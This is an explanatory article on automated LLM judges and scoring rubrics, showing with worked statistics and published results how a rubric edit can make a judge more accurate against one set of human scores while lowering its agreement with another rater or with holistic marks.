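# How tuning a scoring rubric for one rater can lower its agreement with another

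## What is a rubric, and how is agreement between raters measured?

A rubric is a written scoring guide that lists the criteria for a piece of work and describes what the work looks like at each score level. Teachers use rubrics so that two people marking the same essay have a fair chance of giving it the same score. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have also used language models to score work with rubrics. Such a model is called an automated judge (also "LLM judge" or "autorater"), and much recent research tries to improve these judges by rewriting their rubrics.

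Rewriting a rubric can bring a model's scores closer to one set of human scores but move them further from another. Suppose a team at an exam board has 500 essays, each with an overall mark from 1 to 6 given by teachers and a separate expert score for organisation. The team's language model scores organisation badly, so they add three sample essays to the rubric, spell out what separates a 3 from a 4, and have the model score each criterion in a separate request. The model's organisation scores move closer to the experts', but its overall marks, which the team works out from its criterion scores, are now further from the teachers' than before. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) write more generally in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that edits that make people and model individually more accurate may leave the two in disagreement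 with each other, or with the overall judgement. Many of the edits that researchers have tried raise agreement with people, some leave it unchanged and a few lower it.

### Scores, criteria and the quality behind them

The teachers' marks in this example are holistic scores, meaning each essay gets one overall score that considers all the criteria together. The model's scores for organisation, word choice and so on are analytic scores, one for each criterion. To combine these into one mark, the team needs an aggregation rule, such as taking the average. Both kinds of rubric are common. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and counted 37 with analytic rubrics and 26 with holistic ones. A more fine-grained kind has also become popular in work on language models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured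 Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls it the atomic rubric. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question, so the judge decides whether something is present rather than how good it is.

The quality that a rubric is meant to measure is called the construct. Here, it is how good an essay is. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so a rubric can seem to work well and still fail to measure it. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, treat the rubric as a measuring instrument and borrow two terms from educational testing. Reliability means that repeated use of the rubric gives the same results, and validity means that the results support the interpretation people want to give them. A rubric must be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone isn't enough. In 10 of the 48 expert-written rubrics they checked, more of the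 score went to requirements that a panel had judged less essential. The panel consisted of expert personas played by a language model, so the exact count is uncertain. Two careful raters could agree completely when using such a rubric and still pass work that fails the most important requirements.

Rubric optimisation is repeated editing, by people or by a program, to raise a chosen score. The essays that the team uses to choose its edits form the tuning set. The essays it keeps back to test the final version form the held-out set. The split matters because an edit may fit accidents of the tuning essays, such as one marker's dislike of long introductions, and a gain of that kind vanishes on new essays. (Pushing hard on one chosen number also invites comparison with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it.)

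### Accuracy, agreement and four quantities

Accuracy is how closely a rater matches the reference labels, which are the scores that the researchers treat as correct. Agreement is how closely two raters match each other. The difference is clear in tasks such as arithmetic, where the reference label is the true answer and two raters can agree on a wrong one.

Essays have no answer key. In most of the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, the benchmark is human ratings, even though human raters disagree with each other. So when a paper reports that a judge became more accurate, it usually means that the judge's scores moved closer to those of a particular group of people using a particular rubric. The organisation experts and the teachers in the example are two such groups. A change that makes a judge agree more with one group can make it agree less with the other, so reports that it became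 more accurate and less accurate can both be true.

An edit to a rubric can move four quantities, and they need not move together:

- **Judge with people.** How well the automated judge matches human scores. Most validation studies lead with this number.
- **Judge with other judges.** How well several automated judges match one another, or inter-judge agreement.
- **Analytic with holistic.** How well the separate criterion scores, once combined, match the overall score for the same work. One can compute this for people or for a model.
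- **People with people.** How well human raters match one another. An edit can change this only if people also work from the new version, and in many experiments only the judge does.

Researchers also use agreement among people to set the level that a judge should reach. This level, called the human floor, is how well a held-out human rater matches the other humans. A judge that matches teachers only moderately may be doing as well as another teacher would.

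Model judges can agree with one another more than people do. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in many languages, had three language models and three people score texts on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic explained below in which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.82 among the models and 0.69 among the people. The models' scores fell within one point of each other 92% of the time, against 79% for the people. These figures don't measure whether the models agreed with the people, so *M-GATE* separately correlates the models' average score with the people's. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an experiment on clarifying rubrics, preregistered one hypothesis about agreement among five judges and another about agreement with humans, each with its own statistics.

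### What the statistics count, and what they miss

**Exact match** is the share of items on which two raters give the same score. It counts a small disagreement the same as a large one, and it doesn't correct for agreement by chance.

**Mean absolute error** is the average size of the gap between two raters' scores, in points. It ignores the direction of the gap, so an error of one point can come from a judge that always marks one point low or from one that is one point too high as often as too low. Unlike correlation, it does reflect a constant difference between raters. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, points out that a judge that is strict by a constant amount can correlate closely with human graders even when its scores are far from theirs.

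**Cohen's kappa** corrects exact match for luck. Take 100 essays that two raters each pass or fail. Both pass 40, both fail 30, and the other 30 split evenly: 15 that only the first rater passes and 15 that only the second passes. They agree on 70 essays, so observed agreement is 0.70. Each rater passes 55 of the 100. Two raters handing out passes at random at that rate would both pass an essay with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 and both fail it with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. Chance agreement is therefore 0.505. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest gain possible:

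κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters disagree more than chance would produce. Like exact match, plain kappa gives no credit for near misses. It also doesn't show which rater is stricter. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example similar to the one above, in which the judge wrongly fails 10 items and wrongly passes 20, and kappa is 0.40. Swapping the two counts turns a lenient judge into a strict one, but kappa is still 0.40. The paper therefore recommends that researchers also publish the four raw counts.

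Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. In another of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, 10 items in 100 deserve a pass, and a judge passes only five of them and nothing else. Exact match is 0.95 and kappa is about 0.64. A judge that marked every item as a fail without reading it would score 0.90 on exact match and 0 on kappa. Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that when nearly every answer is "no", which happens often in safety evaluation, kappa can drop or fluctuate even though the judges nearly always match, so it reports raw agreement as well.

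*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 automated judges, shows how large the gap between exact match and kappa can get. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, a judge with about 85% exact match had a kappa near 0.48. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if the two verdicts were equally common. The paper's exact match leaves out pairs that people called a tie, so if its kappa includes them, the two figures describe somewhat different sets of items.

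**Quadratic weighted kappa**, or QWK, adapts kappa to ordered scales and is the standard statistic in automated essay scoring. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. In an example from *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026), which uses a scale from 1 to 6, giving a 5 to an essay that people rated 6 is a minor disagreement and giving it a 1 is a severe one. Squaring makes the penalty for the severe disagreement 25 times as large. QWK is one minus the total observed penalty divided by the total penalty expected by chance. The squaring is a convention and may not fit a given rubric, such as one where the step from 3 to 4 decides whether a student passes but the step from 5 to 6 decides nothing. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) raises this objection and adds that QWK depends on how the scores are spread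 and how the scale is defined. Albatarni and Elsayed, in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, also found cases where the size of the dataset, an imbalance between score levels or the range of the scale made QWK unstable or misleading.

**Krippendorff's alpha** is similarly calculated as one minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement, but it works for any number of raters and with missing scores. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two scores, so alphas that use different distance rules aren't directly comparable. Alpha also summarizes a whole panel in one number, so five judges who all differ slightly can get much the same alpha as four who match closely and one who often disagrees with them. Agreement, however it is measured, doesn't show that the scores are valid. In *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of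 agreement statistics, James (2026) notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement.

**Kendall's tau** measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the essays, regardless of the exact scores. It is the number of essay pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Huynh and colleagues chose it because language models often compress or shift the scoring scale compared with people. Tau does not reflect such a shift, which is harmless for ranking essays but serious if there is a fixed pass mark.

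**Macro F1** suits labels such as pass and fail. For each label, F1 combines the share of true cases the judge finds with the share of its uses of that label that are correct. Macro F1 is the average over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In the kappa example, F1 is 0.73 for passes and 0.67 for fails, so macro F1 is 0.70. For the judge that fails everything when 10 items in 100 deserve a pass, macro F1 is 0.47 despite 90% exact match. Macro F1 does not correct for chance or, on an ordered scale, account for how far off a wrong score is.

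These statistics can conflict even on a set of four essays. Suppose the teachers score the essays 2, 3, 4 and 5. A strict judge gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. A second judge gives 2, 4, 3 and 5, which has the same average as the teachers' scores but reverses the order of the middle two essays.

| Statistic | Strict judge (1, 2, 3, 4) | Judge that swaps two essays (2, 4, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0.50 |
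| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | 0.33 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distance) | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Macro F1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The strict judge has a perfect tau but does worse than the second judge on every other measure, and its plain kappa is worse than chance. A rubric edit that turned the second judge into the strict one would raise tau and lower QWK, so whether a paper counted the edit as an improvement would depend on which of the two it reported.

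Real data can also show lower exact agreement alongside a higher alpha. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how language-technology papers report their human annotators, compared people's labels with each other and with a language model's. People matched each other exactly 79.2% of the time, with an alpha of 0.585. The model matched people less often, 74.8% of the time, but with a slightly higher alpha of 0.602.

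A rubric gives each item several scores, so measured agreement depends on how those scores are combined. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with two criteria, one common and easy (kappa 0.9), the other rare and hard (kappa 0.2). Pooling all the decisions gives a kappa of about 0.85, because the easy criterion supplies most of the positive verdicts. Averaging the two criteria's kappas gives 0.55. If each item's verdicts are first combined into a single pass or fail, kappa depends on the weights and the threshold. They also surveyed 24 papers on automated judges and found that researchers seldom state how they handled ties, invalid outputs or a judge's refusal to decide, each of which can change the result. Differences like these are one reason Li and colleagues declined to average across their 65 essay-scoring studies. The QWK values they collected ranged from 0.00 to 0.97.

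## How can two raters both become more accurate and yet agree less?

Two raters may agree on an essay because both are right or because both made the same mistake. When a better rubric corrects one rater's mistake, the raters come to agree if the other already had the essay right, but they come to disagree if the other had made the same mistake. Agreement can therefore fall even when every change is a real improvement.

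### Pass-or-fail essays

Suppose two raters each pass or fail a set of essays, and every essay has a correct verdict. The first rater is right on a share p of the essays and the second on a share q. Let s be the share on which both are wrong. Because there are only two possible verdicts, raters who are both wrong about an essay give it the same verdict, so they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong.

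The raters' error rates are 1 − p and 1 − q. Adding them counts the shared errors twice, so at least one rater is wrong on (1 − p) + (1 − q) − s of the essays. Both are right on the rest, which is p + q − 1 + s. Adding the s on which both are wrong gives

agreement = p + q − 1 + 2s

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) contains the same identity in another form: one rater's accuracy minus the agreement equals the other rater's error rate minus 2s. So agreement equals the first rater's accuracy only if that rater shares exactly half of the second rater's errors.

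The shared errors s can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates. If p + q is at least 1, the two sets of errors can fit side by side without overlapping, so s can be as low as 0. Putting these two extremes into the formula gives the limits

p + q − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |p − q|

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the same limits in a study of whether people and image-recognition networks make mistakes on the same pictures.

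For example, two raters might score the same 100 essays. At first, both are right on the same 70 and give the same wrong scores on the other 30, so they agree on all 100. After a rubric edit, each is right on 80, but the first is wrong on 20 essays and the second on a different 20, so they agree on only 60. Each rater's accuracy has risen by 10 percentage points, while their agreement has fallen by 40.

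This is the largest drop possible, and correcting errors can't produce it alone. The raters used to share the same 30 errors and now have 40 between them, none of them shared, so at least 10 must be new. The table below adds two cases with smaller drops. In the first, the edit only corrects errors, but a different 10 for each rater. In the second, the raters' errors are independent, so they overlap only by chance.

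| | Before the edit | After: different errors corrected | After: independent errors | After: no errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater is right on | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Both right | 70 | 70 | 64 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Agreement | 100 | 80 | 68 | 60 |
| Error consistency | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 | −0.25 |

In general, agreement falls whenever the share of joint errors drops by more than the average of the two accuracy gains.

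The last row of the table adjusts agreement for accuracy. Accurate raters agree often because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of items. To correct for this, Geirhos and colleagues replace chance agreement in the formula for Cohen's kappa with the agreement expected from independent raters with accuracies p and q, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The result, called error consistency, is 0 if errors overlap as much as they would by chance and 1 if they coincide completely. Goel and colleagues extend it to CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. For pass-or-fail verdicts without probabilities, the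 two measures are the same. Both need reference labels to determine each rater's accuracy.

### When only the judge improves

Often only the automated judge uses the new rubric, and the human scores stay the same. Suppose a judge copies all the scores of a human who is right on 70 of 100 essays, and a rubric edit then makes the judge right on 80. The upper limit on their agreement is now 90 essays, which the judge reaches if it corrects 10 of the shared errors and changes nothing else. Agreement could fall as low as 50 if the judge corrected all 30 errors and made 20 new ones. A judge that scored every essay correctly would agree with this human on 70.

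A judge that got worse could have the same level of agreement with the human. If it kept the human's 30 errors and added 10 of its own, its accuracy would fall to 60% and agreement would again be 90%. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence other than the agreement figure.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect when one language model's answers to multiple-choice questions were used as the answer key for other models. This judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

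### Numeric scores

For scores on a scale, correlations can take the place of the percentages. Let A be the judge's scores, B the human's scores and T the construct, here the true quality of each essay. Then

r_AB = r_AT r_BT + ρ √((1 − r_AT²)(1 − r_BT²))

Here r_AB is the correlation between the two raters' scores, r_AT and r_BT are their correlations with the construct T, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A rater's error is the difference between the rater's score and a straight-line prediction of that score from T.

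The derivation is short, and *when is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives it in full. First rescale all three sets of scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each rater's score then splits into a part that follows the construct and an error that is uncorrelated with it:

A = r_AT T + √(1 − r_AT²) E_A

B = r_BT T + √(1 − r_BT²) E_B

After this rescaling, the correlation between two scores is their average product. Multiplying A by B gives four terms, and the two that pair T with an error average to zero. The other two are the terms of the formula, the first being agreement from tracking the construct and the second agreement from making similar errors.

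Suppose both raters correlate 0.6 with the construct and their errors correlate 0.5. The correlation between the raters is then 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.68. An edit raises the judge's correlation with the construct to 0.7 but lowers the correlation between the errors to 0.1. The first term rises to 0.42, but the second shrinks from 0.32 to about 0.06, so the raters correlate at about 0.48. If the error correlation had stayed at 0.5, their correlation would have risen to about 0.71. With this gain in accuracy, a drop in the error correlation from 0.5 to just below about 0.46 is enough to reduce agreement.

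Improving the judge can cause the fall in ρ. Suppose both raters give longer essays higher marks than they deserve, and this bias accounts for half of the error variance in each rater's scores. Each rater's scores correlate 0.6 with true quality, and ρ is 0.5, as in the example above. The team then adds a line to the judge's rubric telling it to ignore length, which removes the judge's bias completely. The judge's correlation with true quality rises from 0.60 to 0.73, but its correlation with the human, who still rewards length, falls from 0.68 to 0.44.

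Agreement can't fall as accuracy rises if the human's scores are themselves the standard of accuracy, because then r_BT is 1, the second term disappears, and r_AB equals r_AT. In the exam-board example, accuracy could rise while agreement fell because the experts' organisation scores were the reference for the edit, while agreement was measured against the teachers' overall marks.

### Correlation as an angle

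Correlation can also be pictured geometrically. Suppose two raters each score the same 100 essays. After we subtract a rater's average from each of that rater's scores, the resulting 100 numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space with 100 dimensions. The correlation between the two raters is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

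Without subtracting the average, the arrows of any two raters would point in broadly similar directions, because marks are nearly always positive. Lipshitz gives a worked example on Columbia University's mathematics site with two sets of five exam scores. The first set is 56, 42, 63, 39 and 52, and the second is 100, 74, 97, 59 and 72. The cosine between the raw lists is 0.995, which would suggest almost perfect correlation. After subtracting the averages, it is 0.87, an angle of about 30 degrees.

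De Finetti (1937) notes in *About “Correlations”* that the angle between two arrows is never larger than the sum of their angles to a third. So if two raters' arrows are both close to the construct's arrow, they must be fairly close to each other.

Three arrows always fit in three-dimensional space, so one can draw them as points on a globe. If the construct is at the North Pole, a rater's angular distance from the pole shows how well the rater tracks the construct. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) relates the three angles using the law of cosines for a sphere, which is the formula above in another notation. On the globe, ρ is the cosine of the difference in longitude between the two raters.

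In the first numeric example, both raters start 53 degrees from the pole and 60 degrees apart in longitude, so they are 47 degrees from each other. The edit moves the judge to 46 degrees from the pole but widens the gap in longitude to 84 degrees. The judge is now closer to the pole but further from the human, at a little over 61 degrees. Points near the pole are close together even when their longitudes differ widely.

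### How much room is there to diverge?

The closer both raters get to perfect accuracy, the less they can disagree. The next table gives the lowest possible agreement when both raters have the same accuracy, or the same correlation with the construct. An accuracy of 0.9 isn't equivalent to a correlation of 0.9, since the two describe different kinds of scores.

| Level of both raters | Lowest pass-or-fail agreement | Agreement with independent errors | Lowest correlation between raters |
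|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 40% | 58% | −0.02 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 68% | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 82% | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 90.5% | 0.81 |

Two raters who are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of essays, but this minimum applies only to raw agreement. If only 5 essays in 100 deserve to fail, a rater who passes every essay is 95% accurate, yet has a kappa of 0 with any rater who fails some essays.

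Judges that score work on a scale with several levels often fall far short of this ceiling. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested automated judges on seven sets of items, including learner essays and chatbot replies, using mostly multi-level criteria. In their main results, no judge matched the human label on more than 72% of decisions in any set. Two raters who each match the label on 72% of decisions could agree with each other on as few as 44%.

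### How much do language models share their errors?

Language models make the same errors far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues looked at 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

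Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges pick the better of two responses, so the pass-or-fail arithmetic applies. Three leading models from different companies were 91–93% accurate, and their errors correlated at 0.56 on average. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For two judges with 92% accuracy, that correlation implies agreement on about 93.5% of items, compared with about 85.3% if their errors were independent. The shared errors add about eight percentage points of agreement without making either judge more accurate.

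Errors are less correlated in other groups of judges. Among ten judges that Hossain and colleagues built from five smaller, openly available models, the average error correlation was 0.21, and between the leading models and the smaller ones it was only 0.07. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine judges. So an edit that removes a judge's errors may greatly reduce its agreement with one partner and hardly affect its agreement with another. Hossain and colleagues could not identify why the leading models' errors are so similar. Item difficulty appears to explain little of the similarity, because adjusting for how hard the smaller models found each item left the correlation almost unchanged on one of their two datasets and lowered it only slightly on the other.

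For numeric scores, the reported correlations are higher still. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. These figures may overstate ρ as the formula defines it, because errors computed by subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts both contain that outcome, which can make them look more alike.

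Faulty reference labels can have a similar effect. If two judges are right and the label is wrong, the analysis counts them as sharing an error. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed with one another more than with human labels on all seven of their multi-level sets. The largest gap was on HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot replies, where the average quadratic weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels. Shared errors would explain this, but so would noisy labels, or a convention that the human raters followed and the rubric left out. On six of the seven sets, nearly all the judges gave lower scores than people did, which is consistent with a missing convention. Adding the convention to only one judge's rubric would bring that judge closer to people and move it away from the other judges. Label noise matters less in Hossain and colleagues' data.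 When they randomly flipped between 1% and 10% of the reference labels, the average error correlation among their ten judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

One of their experiments comes close to the pattern in the worked examples, though it changed the models' training rather than the rubric. They fine-tuned three small models with reinforcement learning and used each with two prompts to make six judges. Average accuracy rose from 61.3% to 62.0%, and the average error correlation fell from 0.174 to 0.153. If all six judges had the average accuracy, a typical pair's agreement would have fallen from about 61% of items to about 60%. Both the drop in agreement and the gain in accuracy are tiny.

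## What happened when researchers edited rubrics and measured agreement with people?

Huynh and colleagues gave two language models edited rubrics, left the human scores unchanged and measured how the models' agreement with those scores changed. Most of the edits increased agreement, though the researchers warn that people and models may diverge. A few edits lowered agreement for one model, and some raised one kind of agreement while lowering another.

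### The essays, the instructions and the edits

The essays come from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a public collection of more than 21,000 school essays on eight tasks, with holistic scores from trained raters. Huynh and colleagues used three of the tasks. For task 1, eighth-graders wrote a persuasive essay, and for tasks 4 and 6, tenth-graders responded to a passage. A later dataset, ASAP++, adds human scores for separate criteria. Task 1 has five (ideas, organisation, word choice, sentence fluency and conventions), and tasks 4 and 6 have four each (content, prompt adherence, language and narrativity), for a total of 13.

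A second experiment used InfoBench, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions. Three experts gave each of 250 chatbot replies an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about its parts, such as whether every chapter in a list has a description.

The judges were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, two 2024 models that newer ones have since surpassed. Each judge scored the criteria with three versions of the rubric. The batched version put all the criteria into one request. The separate version used one request per criterion, so that a bad impression from one criterion couldn't affect the next score. The edited version also used separate requests and added background about the task and three examples that people had scored high, medium and low. For the holistic essay scores, the original rubric came with 10 to 18 sample essays, which the edited version cut to three.

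Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau. To see which changes might be luck, they recalculated it on 1,000 random resamples of the data (bootstrapping). They counted a change as significant if its 95% interval excluded zero, and they widened the interval when comparing three versions. The human scores all came from existing datasets, so it is unknown whether people would have scored differently with the edited rubrics.

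### Most edits to the essay rubrics helped

The table counts the criteria, out of 13, on which a judge's agreement with people rose significantly, showed no significant change or fell significantly.

| Change to the judge's rubric | GPT-4o: rose / no clear change / fell | Llama: rose / no clear change / fell |
|---|---|---|
| Batched to separate | 6 / 3 / 4 | 11 / 2 / 0 |
| Separate to edited | 13 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 8 / 3 |
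| Batched to edited | 11 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 6 / 0 |

With GPT-4o, adding the background and examples raised agreement with people on every criterion. The gains were largest on task 1, where tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554 for word choice and from 0.362 to 0.472 for conventions. On task 4, where the model already agreed well with people, the gains were only 0.01 to 0.03.

The same additions did little for Llama. On task 1, they lowered its agreement with people from 0.547 to 0.507 for word choice, from 0.559 to 0.523 for sentence fluency and from 0.547 to 0.529 for organisation. Without examples, Llama already agreed with people on word choice about as well as GPT-4o did with examples. The examples may have given GPT-4o information about the scale that Llama already had.

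The three drops are weaker evidence than they look, because all the task 1 criteria used the same three sample essays. If those essays misled Llama, they could have lowered several scores at once. The bootstrap doesn't account for this, because it resamples the essays being scored, not the examples in the rubric. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the background, because the edited version added both.

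Separate requests clearly helped Llama, but GPT-4o's results were mixed. On task 4, GPT-4o did better in the batched version on content, the first criterion listed (0.696 against 0.673), and worse on language, the third (0.595 against 0.627). Newer judges may not need separate requests. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three of them both ways on student chemistry answers and classed the two methods as equivalent. Scoring the whole rubric at once changed accuracy by −0.9 to +2.2 percentage points.

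### Where the measures moved apart

After the edit, Llama's criterion scores on task 1 agreed less with people's scores but more with its own holistic scores. Agreement with the holistic scores rose from 0.685 to 0.711 when Llama's holistic rubric included the full set of sample essays, and from 0.736 to 0.768 when it included three. A team that checked only whether the model's scores were consistent with one another would have kept the edit.

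Similarly, cutting the sample essays in GPT-4o's holistic rubric for task 1 lowered the model's agreement with people from 0.437 to 0.387. With the same change, tau between its holistic scores and the criterion scores it gave in separate requests rose from 0.756 to 0.792.

Agreement between the two judges could also move differently from their agreement with people:

| Edit | GPT-4o with people | Llama with people | GPT-4o with Llama |
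|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, word choice: separate to edited | 0.452 → 0.554 | 0.547 → 0.507 | 0.616 → 0.639 |
| Task 6, holistic: full set of examples to three | 0.629 → 0.644 | 0.666 → 0.680 | 0.790 → 0.782 |
| Task 6, content: batched to edited | 0.652 → 0.676 | 0.648 → 0.694 | 0.779 → 0.772 |
| Instruction following, holistic: no examples to three | 0.536 → 0.585 | 0.470 → 0.578 | 0.752 → 0.724 |

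On word choice, the judges agreed more with each other, although one agreed less with people. In the other three rows, both judges agreed more with people but slightly less with each other, which can happen if they stop making some of the same errors. The gains in agreement with people are significant on task 6 but not on instruction following. The paper gives no significance tests for agreement between the judges, and drops of 0.007 and 0.008 could easily be noise. These cases are also exceptions, since going from separate to edited rubrics raised agreement between the judges on 12 of the 13 essay criteria.

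The essay results did not show the exam board's problem, in which criterion scores improve but the combined mark drifts away from the teachers' overall marks. With GPT-4o, the edited rubrics brought the combined criterion scores closer to people's holistic scores on all three tasks, most of all on task 1, where agreement rose from 0.279 to 0.401. With Llama on task 1, this agreement hardly changed (0.467 to 0.470), even though agreement on three of the five criteria fell. The closest match to the exam board's problem is GPT-4o on instruction following, where agreement on the yes-or-no questions rose from 0.464 to 0.471 while agreement between the combined answers and people's overall scores fell from 0.474 to 0.459. Neither change is significant.

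### Are the models more consistent than people?

For both models, holistic scores matched analytic scores more closely than they did for people. The table shows this for the essays, when the holistic rubric included its full set of examples.

| Holistic scores with combined analytic scores | Task 1 | Task 4 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.591 | 0.656 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4o, separate | 0.756 | 0.838 | 0.781 |
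| GPT-4o, edited | 0.839 | 0.876 | 0.842 |
| Llama, separate | 0.685 | 0.854 | 0.803 |
| Llama, edited | 0.711 | 0.869 | 0.864 |

Huynh and colleagues suggest that each model applies the same understanding of essay quality with either rubric. They also point out that the comparison favours the models, because the same model produced both sets of scores, while the two sets of human scores came from different people.

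The two human rubrics also don't measure quite the same thing. Task 1 raters using the ASAP rubric are supposed to disregard errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar, whereas ASAP++ has a criterion for conventions. Only ASAP counts audience awareness. Someone who followed both rubrics faithfully would therefore produce two sets of scores that didn't fully agree. A tau of 0.839 between a model's two sets of scores may mean that the model is very consistent, or that it is overlooking the differences between the rubrics.

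How the criterion scores are combined also matters. Huynh and colleagues ranked one essay above another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule, called Pareto dominance, avoids choosing weights for the criteria, but a disagreement on a single criterion can undo a ranking.

### Splitting instructions into yes-or-no questions

InfoBench avoids the mismatch between rubrics because its yes-or-no questions break down the same instructions that the overall score covers. Splitting up the task still didn't improve agreement with people. GPT-4o's agreement was 0.536 for overall scores without examples, 0.464 when it answered each question separately and 0.167 when it answered them all in one request. Llama's figures were 0.470, 0.445 and 0.166. The models answered yes far too often when they were given all the questions at once.

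The drop from 0.536 to 0.464 may make splitting look worse than it is. Huynh and colleagues averaged the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each, so the judges' scores were finely graded. The human answers were only yes or no, so many of them tie. If tau was calculated on individual answers, as the paper's description suggests, even a judge that ranked every "yes" above every "no" could reach only about 0.71. The limit is higher for a five-point overall score. The drop from 0.464 to 0.167 doesn't have this problem, since both figures use the same human answers.

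Examples had less effect in InfoBench than in the essay experiment. Adding them to the separate questions changed GPT-4o's agreement with people from 0.464 to 0.471 and Llama's from 0.445 to 0.426, and neither change was significant. The essay examples answered the same task as the essay being scored, while the InfoBench examples used different instructions and questions.

### Items on which people disagree

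A judge's agreement with people depended heavily on whether the people agreed with one another. Huynh and colleagues grouped the InfoBench replies by how many of the three experts gave the same overall score.

| Experts' overall scores | Share of replies | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, three examples | Llama, no examples | Llama, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 25.9% | 0.792 | 0.803 | 0.730 | 0.865 |
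| Two the same | 53.3% | 0.559 | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.625 |
| All different | 20.9% | 0.220 | 0.268 | 0.083 | 0.229 |

For each judge, the gap between the top and bottom rows is several times as large as the gain from adding examples. Part of the gap arises because three different whole-number scores between 1 and 5 always average between 2 and 4, so the replies in the bottom row have similar human averages and are hard to rank. Replies on which everyone agrees can have any score from 1 to 5, and many are probably clear successes or failures.

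The effect is less clear in the essays. On task 4, GPT-4o's tau was 0.687 where the two human raters agreed and 0.525 where they didn't. The difference was small on task 6 (0.659 against 0.642) and absent on task 1 (0.450 against 0.454). Huynh and colleagues think the scoring rules may explain this, because task 1 averages the two raters' scores while the other tasks use one rater's score or bring in a third rater.

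### Does a more detailed rubric help?

An older experiment, *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024), found that more detailed instructions improved a judge's agreement with people only slightly. It compared three levels of instruction on 34 criteria from eight datasets. The first asked the judge to rate quality in general. The second named a criterion, such as "logicality", without defining it. The third gave a full rubric, with a definition and a description of each score. The table shows the average correlation with human scores for four of the judges.

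| Judge | General quality | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |

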